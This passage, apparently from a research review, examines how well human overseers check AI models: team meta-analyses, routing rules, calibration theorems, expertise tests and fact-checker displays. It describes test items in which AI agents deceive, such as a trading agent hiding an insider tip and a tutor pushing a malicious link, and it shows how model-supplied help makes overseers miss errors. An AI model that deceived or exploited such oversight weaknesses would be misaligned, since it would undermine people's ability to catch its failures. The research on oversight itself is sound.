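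The −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others didn't measure the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. But the pattern is the same as in the 2024 study, which is striking because the two sets of papers hardly overlap. Teams that divided the work did better here too, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

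Trials with doctors mostly fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But again, they didn't clearly do better than the AI alone.

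Augmentation can be very large when people start from a low score. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students identified the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% of the time without one. The model clearly helped the students, but these two scores don't show whether the students improved on the model's answers, because students who copied a good model's answers would also have scored higher.

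A higher average can also hide a loss of independence. According to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted more of its correct recommendations (77%, compared with 34% otherwise) but resisted fewer of its incorrect ones (35%, compared with 92%). For an overseer, the drop in resistance to incorrect recommendations could matter more than the increased adoption of correct ones.

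Higher scores on written cases may not mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. The adjusted estimate suggested a modest benefit but was not statistically significant.

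*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed a large dataset of answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People worked first alone and then in conversation with a model. Alone, people got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%, but together they did better than either. People also improved when they talked to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 39% right alone. They improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

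Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which the AI gave an answer and an explanation but couldn't reply to questions. Teams in that experiment did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to question the AI therefore seems to matter. When someone who doubts an answer asks the model to justify a step, the person may notice the mistake or the model may correct it.

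However, a conversation also gives the model a second try. Some of the improvement might have come from that rather than from the person's knowledge, so it would be useful to compare the teams with GPT-4o after it had reconsidered its own answers. GPT-4o was also only about 15 points ahead of the average participant. Its users could follow much of what it was doing, which may not be true of someone overseeing a superhuman model.

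### Does the average mean much?

Results in the 2024 meta-analysis vary so much that their average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement. An estimated 97.7% of the variation between results comes from something other than sampling error (the I² statistic). Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.09. If these effects follow a bell curve centred on −0.23, about 42% of arrangements produce synergy. The share was similar in decision tasks scored by accuracy, where the team came out ahead in 140 of 315 results (44%).

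It's therefore quite plausible that a given team does better than both the person alone and the model alone. But its designers need to measure this, because it's slightly more likely that the team doesn't.

Some of the AI in these experiments was old and weak even for its time. Teams scored −0.59 with simpler statistical models and −0.02 with deep learning, the technique behind modern language models. Results improved over time, from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023. Neither of the last two figures is clearly different from zero, so the 2022 and 2023 studies show no overall loss.

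Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may have become better at designing experiments that bring out synergy. The tasks may also have changed. Teams outperformed the AI alone by 0.82 in 2022, and such large gains over the AI mostly occurred where people were the stronger partner. The later result of −0.35 for generative AI makes steady progress doubtful. A stronger AI would not obviously help, since teams fell furthest behind where the AI was better than the person.

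Publication bias may have inflated the +0.64 gain. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed people improving with AI. They found no such signs for the −0.23 synergy estimate.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out that researchers often conclude that participants relied on an AI too much or too little without having given them enough information to work out how much they should rely on it. Of 39 studies from 2018 to 2021 that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to identify the best answer.

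One of their examples is an experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight. In a simplified version, participants know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how often flights run late. If the AI is equally accurate on late and punctual flights, a flight it predicts will be late has an 80% chance of being late when half of all flights are, but only about a 31% chance when one in ten is. Even a perfectly rational participant couldn't tell which figure to use, so it seems unfair to call participants biased for choosing wrongly.

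This objection is strong against claims that people are irrational, but weaker against the −0.23. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-run experiment can still show whether giving people an AI changes their performance. If a team scores 69% and the AI alone scores 73%, the team did worse, whether or not the people were at fault. The objection does mean that people might do better if they knew more about the AI's reliability. That is more encouraging for a medical device with a known error rate than for a new model whose errors its developers can't count.

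### Letting people learn

People can also learn from experience how reliable an AI is, if they see the right answer after each case. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included such feedback. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback, which would make it hard to learn the AI's strengths.

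Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback.

| Arrangement | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations may therefore have seemed useless in the original meta-analysis because most participants never found out which explanations had misled them. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound sensible, but someone who sees the correct answers may notice, for example, that the AI is often wrong when it relies on the background of a photograph, and start to distrust it in those cases.

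The evidence is still thin. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned who got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. But most studies reported an average over all cases, including the early ones before people had learned much. Berger and colleagues point out that this could hide some of the benefit.

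This is one of the more hopeful findings for human oversight, since it suggests that some of the losses come from giving people an unfamiliar system and never telling them how well they did. But feedback requires someone to know the right answer, which gets harder as models surpass their overseers.

### Which comparison suits oversight

We can reasonably compare a bird-watching app with its user on accuracy. If the app names more birds correctly, the user might as well accept its answers, and little harm follows if it confuses two kinds of finch. For oversight, though, the AI alone is the right baseline only if we can trust it alone, which oversight is meant to establish. The experimenters could score the AI because they had an answer key, which the overseer of a superhuman model will often lack.

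Vaccaro and colleagues consider it appropriate to compare the team with the person alone when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when the AI's goals conflict with human values. They add that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

Augmentation is a poor target for oversight, because a person can achieve it without overseeing anything. In the hotel-review task, someone who copied every answer from the AI would have raised their score from 55% to 73%, more than the real participants managed. Across the meta-analysis, augmentation was larger when the AI was better than the person, at 0.74 compared with 0.40 when the person was better. The +0.64 mostly measures how much the AI helps the person do the task, while an overseer's job is to protect others from the AI's failures.

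The −0.23 is more useful to an overseer's employer, because it roughly indicates how much human involvement reduces ordinary accuracy. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what the person prevents.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, including 20 ordinary mistakes that each cause a loss of 1. It also has a probability p of causing a disaster, which would be a loss of 1,000. An overseer adds 30 ordinary mistakes by overruling good decisions, but has a probability c of stopping the disaster. The expected loss is 20 + 1,000p for the model alone and 50 + 1,000p(1 − c) with the overseer.

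| Chance of disaster (p) | Expected cost, model alone | Expected cost with overseer | Overseer worthwhile if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 60 − 10c | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | 120 | 150 − 100c | 30% |
| 50% | 520 | 550 − 500c | 6% |

The overseer lowers accuracy in every row, from 98% of decisions correct to 95%. But when the chance of disaster is 10%, an overseer who would stop half of such disasters reduces the expected loss from 120 to 100. An overseer who stopped only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, would increase it from 120 to about 136. If the chance of disaster were 50%, even that overseer would reduce the expected loss.

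Experiments on human-AI teams mostly help to estimate the 30 extra mistakes. They suggest that this number grows as the AI becomes better than the person, since teams fell further behind when the AI was the stronger partner. But they provide almost no evidence about p, and not much about c, because the AI in them made ordinary mistakes on ordinary cases. Two people could therefore accept every result and still disagree about whether a model needs a human overseer, if only one of them thinks it might be dangerous.

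The −0.23 still matters to someone who distrusts the AI, because distrust is a good reason to want a check but doesn't make a particular person an effective one. An overseer who accepts nearly everything can even do harm, because the organisation may put more trust in decisions that a person has approved.

An organisation has alternatives to the overseer besides running the model unsupervised. The same money might pay for a second model to check the first, or for an expert to examine a few decisions thoroughly rather than glance at all of them. The organisation could also have people do the task without the model. The +0.64 may overstate the team's advantage over people working alone, because it leaves out the risk that the model causes a disaster, which the organisation would avoid by not using it.

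## Count the model's errors that the human catches

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right. Ann and Ben check the same 100 items, and each gets 70 right. Ann is right only where the model is also right, so she can't improve on it. Ben is right on 55 of the items the model got right and 15 of the 20 it got wrong, so he can catch some of its mistakes even though he is no more accurate than Ann.

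Opportunity is the share of all items that the human gets right and the model gets wrong (15% for Ben, 0% for Ann). Risk is the share that the model gets right and the human gets wrong (25% for Ben, 10% for Ann). The correction rate is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the human is right, or opportunity divided by the model's error rate. Ben's is 15/20, or 75%.

To benefit from Ben, someone has to decide when to use his answer instead of the model's. Researchers call a rule that decides this item by item a router. A perfect router would pick a right answer whenever either Ben or the model had one, so it would score 80 + 15 = 95%, which is the ceiling for this pair. A real router scores

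model's accuracy + opportunity captured − risk incurred.

Always following Ben would capture the whole 15% but incur the whole 25%, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%.

### A small opportunity, almost unused

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Some questions test reading comprehension, obscure facts or graduate-level science. Others show a conversation with an AI assistant and ask whether the assistant is behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the study took its most common answer as the model's answer. At least three raters recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, also answered each question, and the study took the majority answer as the human answer.

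Xu and colleagues left one set of simple factual questions out of the routing test because the model got 98.3% of them right. They tuned the routers on some of the other questions and tested them on the remaining 952. People got 49.9% of these right and the model got 68.9%. The opportunity, meaning the share of questions that people got right and the model got wrong, was only 8.9%. People were therefore right on roughly 29% of the questions the model missed, and a perfect router would have scored about 78%.

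The actual routers relied on the confidence that the model and the raters stated, adjusted to better match how often they were right. One router used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Another also required the raters to be confident. The best router scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone, or about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small.

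Routing on confidence can't work well unless the model is less confident when it is wrong. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. GPT-5-mini scored about 0.8 across the benchmark, but about 0.5 on the conversations with possibly deceptive assistants. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring and adjusting its confidence on those conversations, and none did noticeably better than chance.

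That is unfortunate, because people and the model made quite different mistakes on these conversations. In one set, people noticed when an assistant was steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model flagged suspicious links. In another, people recognised the kinds of fraud they might meet in daily life, while the model caught wrong payment amounts hidden in routine work.

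For the questions on which the model was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 of these questions, the accuracy of individual raters rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The majority vote improved less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, which put it one question ahead of the model.

Raters improved mainly by agreeing with the model more often when it was right. Their individual accuracy on those questions rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance, and they still adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time.

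In another arrangement, the model split each question into smaller ones, sent raters the ones it had low confidence in, and combined the answers. This helped with questions that require combining several facts, but it failed on all 17 conversations with possibly deceptive assistants. In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a discussion about gardening. The model's ten smaller questions were about topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none were about whether the tutor had a hidden motive.

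This study probably understates what a good overseer could do. The raters were not experts, and some of the questions would be too hard for almost anyone outside the relevant field. The raters could also use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, which may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

### Nearly four thousand safety tasks

Shi and colleagues chose tasks closer to actual oversight, such as judging whether an assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Their 416 raters also came from Prolific. Three people rated each of the 3,957 items without help, and the study used their most common answer. It mainly compared the raters with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

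| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People were slightly less accurate than Sonnet, but they correctly answered 36.7% of the items it got wrong. A perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever either the person or Sonnet gives it, would have scored 78.0%. The possible gain would have been larger if people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, because both would then have been wrong on only 13% of the items instead of 22%. But items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

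A developer might use a second model instead of a person to check the first. Shi and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the 3,163 items not used for tuning, a router that picked the right answer whenever either source had it could reach 79.1% accuracy with Sonnet and people, but only 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini. People were no more accurate than Gemini, but their errors overlapped less with Sonnet's. The correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between the two models. A developer who knew when to trust the checker would therefore gain more from people than from the second model.

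The overall figure combines very different tasks. On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, as an overseer should, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, people got 38% right and Sonnet 84%, so most human objections would have been mistakes.

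The kind of error people correct also matters. In one set of items, an AI trading agent reported to its manager, sometimes concealing that it had used an insider tip. People cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had wrongly called deceptive, but they caught no deceptive report that Sonnet had missed. Sonnet caught four that they had missed. The correction rate counts clearing an honest agent the same as catching a dishonest one, so anyone mainly worried about deception should count them separately.

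### More accurate, but fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of help. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a reason, but not Sonnet's confidence in them. Others worked with Gemini, which split the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about.

| | Overall accuracy | Right when the model is right | Correction rate |
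|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet: no help | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Compared with Sonnet: candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| Compared with Gemini: no help | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Compared with Gemini: smaller questions | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the correction rate fell by about two fifths with both kinds of help. With Sonnet's candidate answers, even a perfect router could have reached only about 72% accuracy, down from 78%.

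Judged by average accuracy, the last row shows synergy, because raters working with Gemini did better than both unaided people and Gemini alone, which got about 63.4% right. They corrected fewer of Gemini's errors than unaided raters did, but they also overturned far fewer of its right answers, which more than made up for it. But if missing one of the model's errors is more than about 1.4 times as bad as overturning a right answer, the unaided raters were better overseers. For most safety work, the ratio is surely higher. Raters with either kind of help also approved more unsafe plans for the household robot. Without help they wrongly approved 10% of the detailed ones, compared with 15% when Gemini split up the task and 19% when they saw Sonnet's candidates.

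On one set of deception tasks, when Sonnet's favourite candidate answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one conversation there, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their own demographic. The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is a man. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet favoured the candidate answer that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the candidates agreed, one of them with complete confidence.

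In the study by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, seeing the model's answers did not lower the correction rate. This may be because Xu and colleagues offered help only where the model was unsure, so raters were less likely to see a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues offered help on every item, including those where the model was confidently wrong.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign raters to the different kinds of help, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. On two sets of factual questions, the assistants couldn't search the web, but the versions of Sonnet and Gemini used for comparison could. On one of these sets, accuracy with Sonnet's candidate answers fell by 26 points, and bad advice may explain much of that drop.

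Small mistakes in handling the data can also produce large apparent effects. At one point, some unaided panels had about seven raters and the assisted panels about three, which made unaided people look better because more of them had voted. At another point, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers on one set because of their formatting. After the researchers fixed both problems, the correction rate still fell by about 15 points with two different models and two different kinds of help. Differences between groups of raters seem unlikely to explain a drop that large.

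### Routers that mostly pick a side

People and models made different enough mistakes in this study that a good router could have gained more than ten points. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, each with up to three routing rules. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the routers averaged 0.3 points less than the better of the two sources. This comparison is slightly harsh on the routers because the better source was also chosen with hindsight for each set of tasks. Across all test items, the best rules for choosing between Sonnet and unaided people gained 0.9 points over Sonnet, out of a possible 12.1. Routing has worked better elsewhere, including in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

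Many of the routers hardly used one of their two sources. One always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected the model. Another used people's answers on only 54 of 3,163 items and captured 15 of those corrections. Repeating a question didn't expose the model's confident mistakes either. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 unsafe household tasks that people had judged correctly, and a router that followed whichever source was more consistent kept Sonnet's answer on all 39.

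Shi and colleagues also tried routing by subject. They gave a language model the patterns that Xu and colleagues found, such as people being better at spotting social manipulation, and asked it to decide who should answer each question. On average, this scored about a point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns from one collection of tasks apparently didn't carry over to another.

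Access to a model's internal activity didn't solve the problem. With Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, the researchers trained a router directly on records of whether the person or the model had been right. It sent 96% of the questions to people. No method consistently beat the better of person or model alone across tasks.

### Why confidence isn't enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that following whoever is more confident, the human or the AI, can make things worse even when both are calibrated, and that the same is true of almost any other fixed rule.

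Suppose judges A and B each read 45 statements, some true and some false, and estimate the probability that each statement is true.

| Number of statements | Truth | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | True | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | False | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | False | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | True | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Judges A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Each gives 40 statements a 0.9 probability of being true, and 36 of those are true. Each gives another five a probability of 0.2, and one of those is true. If they answer "true" whenever their probability is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise, each gets 40 of the 45 right.

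One way to combine the judges is to follow whichever is more confident. When they disagree, one gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.2. Since 0.9 is further from 0.5, the pair answers "true", which is wrong all eight times. The pair also gets the last statement wrong, so it scores 36, four fewer than either judge alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55 for each disagreement, so the pair again answers "true" and scores 36.

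With hindsight, the better rule is to answer "false" whenever either judge says 0.2, which scores 44. But on another 45 statements, the same rule can do worse than either A or B alone, even if both are again perfectly calibrated. In one such set, both judges say 0.9 for 27 statements, of which 24 are true. They disagree about six, three in each direction, and all six are true. Both say 0.2 for the remaining 12, which are all false.

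| Rule | Right in first batch | Right in second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A alone, or B alone | 40 | 39 |
| Follow the more confident judge | 36 | 42 |
| Answer "false" if either says 0.2 | 44 | 36 |

The probabilities don't reveal which batch the judges are looking at. When A gives 0.9, A is right 90% of the time overall, but when A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.2, A is right 0% of the time in the first batch and 100% in the second. Routing requires knowing how often A is right given B's probability, which calibration doesn't measure because it describes each judge separately.

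The theorem generalizes this to any fixed rule that turns the judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. If such a rule never does worse than the least accurate judge on any task, it must essentially always follow the same judge. To prove this, Peng and colleagues consider a rule that sometimes departs from each judge. For each judge, they construct a task on which departing from that judge is a mistake and the rule does no better than the other judges. Combining these tasks gives one on which the rule does worse than every judge.

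The exception is a judge who is certain. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, whatever another judge says. So one party can safely make the decisions while the other overrules only when certain. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, for the same reason that 0.9 wasn't enough above. This suggests that an overseer could leave most decisions to the model and step in only for obvious errors. But that requires people whose certainty is reliable, and the rater who was completely confident about the eating-disorder conversation was wrong.

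The theorem shows that a rule can't be safe on every possible task, though it may still be safe on a particular one. The theorem applies only to yes-or-no questions on which all mistakes count equally. If a judge's penalty is instead the square of the distance between the stated probability and the truth, averaging the judges' probabilities never does worse than the worst judge. Whether a similar theorem holds for questions with more than two possible answers is still open.

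### What would make routing work

Human oversight would work better if the person's errors were independent of the model's. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of jurors is more accurate than a single juror if each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Three such jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict by majority vote 78% of the time. But the same sentence in a transcript can mislead both a person and a model, so a developer can't assume that their errors are independent, and in the study by Shi and colleagues they clearly weren't.

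The other remedy is joint data, a record of both judges' answers to the same items along with the correct answers. Such a record of the first batch would show that a disagreement means "false". Shi and colleagues found a real example in questions that asked which of four statements about a culture were true. Among the questions that only one side got entirely right, people were right on 96 and Sonnet on 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one statement as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right on 133 and people on 20. A router could exploit this pattern, but it exists partly because nearly all of these questions had exactly one true statement.

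Most of the routers in both studies had learned from joint data, so the theorem explains only part of their failure. Their records contained little more than confidence scores, and the meaning of those scores varied by task. For instance, when at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right more often than Sonnet in disagreements on the cultural questions (33 to 17) but less often on a set of reasoning puzzles (11 to 17). A single confidence threshold will be wrong for one of these tasks. Separate thresholds would require enough checked answers for each kind of task. Xu and colleagues had only about 40 to learn from in each of their three sets of deception tasks, so they set shared thresholds for all three.

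### Testing whether experts know something extra

Before building a router, a developer might check whether people know anything that the algorithm doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that pairs patients who look identical to the algorithm and swaps the doctors' decisions about them. If the doctors knew nothing more than the algorithm, swapping should help about as often as it hurts. If it mostly hurts, the doctors must have told the patients apart using information the algorithm didn't have.

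In symbols, the test tries to reject the hypothesis

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's decision and X is everything the algorithm can use. The hypothesis states that once you know X, the expert's decision tells you nothing more about the outcome. To test it, the researchers pair up the most similar cases and swap the decisions in each pair with probability one half. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones. If that almost never happens, the experts probably know something that isn't in X.

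They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score, calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, can help doctors decide whom to admit. The doctors' decisions were right for only 55% of patients, mainly because they admitted many who turned out not to need it. Admitting only patients above the score's best cut-off would have been right for 79%. But among 1,808 pairs of patients, 66 swaps made the doctors' decisions worse and only 4 made them better. The doctors evidently knew something that the score leaves out. For example, they could ask a patient about blood-thinning drugs.

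The 79% is also less impressive than it looks, because using the score at that cut-off would have sent home 27% of the patients who later needed urgent treatment, returned to hospital or died. The doctors sent home about 1% of them.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test from doctors to college advisers, to check whether the advisers' actions predict students' later results in ways that administrative data can't explain. To apply the test to people overseeing a language model, a developer could let X be the model's own verdict and confidence, pair transcripts that the model rated equally suspicious, and swap the reviewers' verdicts within each pair. If the swapped verdicts were less accurate, the reviewers would be adding information that the model's rating lacks.

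Passing the test shows that a contribution is possible, not that anyone knows how to use it. The test is also difficult to apply when X is something as complex as an X-ray or a long transcript, because hardly any two are alike. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that may look different but that no algorithm in a chosen set can usefully tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every algorithm f in the set,

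|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. In other words, within the group, no algorithm's predictions have more than a weak relationship with the outcome. If human predictions do have one, it makes sense to use them there. The researchers prove that a simple formula based on the human predictions then beats every algorithm in the set within that group. Its average squared error is lower by at least 4c² − 2α, where c is the covariance between the human predictions and the outcome. Where people add nothing, the formula ignores them.

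They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, some showing a collapsed lung. Three radiologists did about as well overall as eight leading algorithms. But on 148 of the X-rays, all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung, while the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients who didn't have one. Each algorithm scored zero in this group on a measure of how closely verdicts track the truth, because it gave the same verdict for every patient, and all three radiologists scored higher.

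But the radiologists also missed some collapsed lungs. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had one, so the algorithms were right 106 times by flagging everyone. The radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. They clearly saw something in these X-rays that the algorithms had missed, but replacing the algorithms' verdicts with theirs would have prevented almost no errors overall. Their verdicts would be worth using only if a false alarm does more harm than a missed diagnosis, or if their doubts lead someone to examine the patient again.

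All these methods need past cases with known outcomes. Hospitals have them because patients recover, return or die. Such cases are much harder to get for deception, since a successful lie stays in the records as an honest answer.

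## Choose what the overseer is shown

Besides an answer, a model can give its overseer reasons, a confidence score, quotations from its sources, or the best case for the opposite answer. Such help can backfire, as it did for the raters in the study by Shi and colleagues, who corrected fewer mistakes when they had it. But perhaps only some kinds of help backfire. If so, similar people working with the same model should do better when someone changes what they are shown.

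### One fact-checker, ten displays

Jain and colleagues tested this with 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim, and then rated the sentence accurate or inaccurate. It was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters from Prolific, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time. About five people rated each sentence, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to the paper's appendix).

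The fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain of about 30 more correct verdicts may be slightly overstated, because they chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

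They then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was worst at. Ten groups of about 72 people rated sentences the AI had low confidence on. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's work. Three of the groups show the pattern.

| What raters saw | Right on all 280 sentences | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
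|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the rest of its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.)

Only search results with selected quotations clearly raised raters' accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the AI's reasoning and verdicts were added, raters did even better on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but they got more than half of the sentences it had misjudged wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning also caused over-reliance, even though the score on the misjudged sentences was never much above 60%. A verdict alone caused less over-reliance, and that effect could be due to chance.

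Offering some raters double pay for getting at least 80% right didn't solve the problem. Among raters working without AI help, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI had misjudged (67.1% compared with 61.4%). But raters offered the bonus still over-relied on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdicts, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

### Why quotations work better than verdicts

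Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's search may have been useful even when its conclusion was wrong. One of their sample displays concerns the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. An adult needs 40 milligrams a day, according to one quotation, and 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams, according to another. Anyone can compare the two numbers. If the AI reasoned badly about them, a rater shown only the quotations would not see that reasoning, while a rater shown both would have to notice the mistake and then resist the AI's conclusion.

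With quotations, people thus have less searching to do, but they still have to judge for themselves. The selection seems to matter too, because raters who saw only search results, without selected quotations, were right 68.7% of the time, hardly more than unaided raters.

This display protects people from an AI's bad conclusions, but not from a bad choice of evidence. Software checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, but it could not check that the AI had chosen the quotations fairly. A deceptive model could mislead people with accurate quotations, as a film poster can make a bad review look like praise. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker to imitate careful human fact-checkers, so their experiment provides little evidence about that danger.

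Even with quotations, people who rated all the sentences did worse than the AI alone. The pair beat the AI only when people's answers were used just for the sentences on which the AI was uncertain.

### Practice changes which help is useful

The study's best result came from another round, open to all previous participants. Raters saw the search results and quotations, and each sentence received enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

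That is two points more than the 89.3% from unaided raters, but those raters worked in the first round, before anyone had practised. When Jain and colleagues compared the two arrangements again in a later round, with more experienced raters, accuracy on the full set was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Practice may therefore explain much of the two-point difference.

By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, had become harmful. Raters who saw it were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who worked alone. This makes sense because an adviser who is right 60% of the time has little to offer someone who is right 74% of the time, unless that person can tell good advice from bad.

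A display that helps new reviewers may therefore stop helping them later. Sending the uncertain sentences to people, however, produced better results than the AI alone in every round.

### Getting good answers from an unreliable model

The fact-checkers could look things up, but some overseers will have little to go on except what the model tells them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study this, which researchers call sandwiching. They pick a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less so than experts. The participants try to get correct answers with help from the model but not from the experts, and the researchers then compare the participants' answers with the experts' to see how well they did.

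Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran such a test in 2022. Participants who talked to an unreliable language model about factual knowledge and reading comprehension questions did better than either the model or people alone. This was encouraging because it suggested that ordinary people could get more correct answers by questioning a model they had no reason to trust than by simply accepting its answers.

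But a person can also outscore a model without examining anything it says. Suppose the model is right on 75% of questions in every subject, and the person knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100 for certain. If the person answers those 20 and copies the model on the other 80, they get 20 + 60 = 80 right, compared with 75 for the model alone. This advantage shrinks as models learn the facts that people used to know better.

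*Confirmation bias* presents some evidence that this happened. In the 2022 data, participants whose final answers to the factual questions were right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those whose answers were wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model had exposed many mistakes, we might expect participants who sent more messages to be right more often. But people probably also send more messages about questions they find hard, which would produce the same pattern. And on the reading-comprehension questions, the number of messages made no difference. So existing knowledge probably explains part of the earlier success, but perhaps not all of it.

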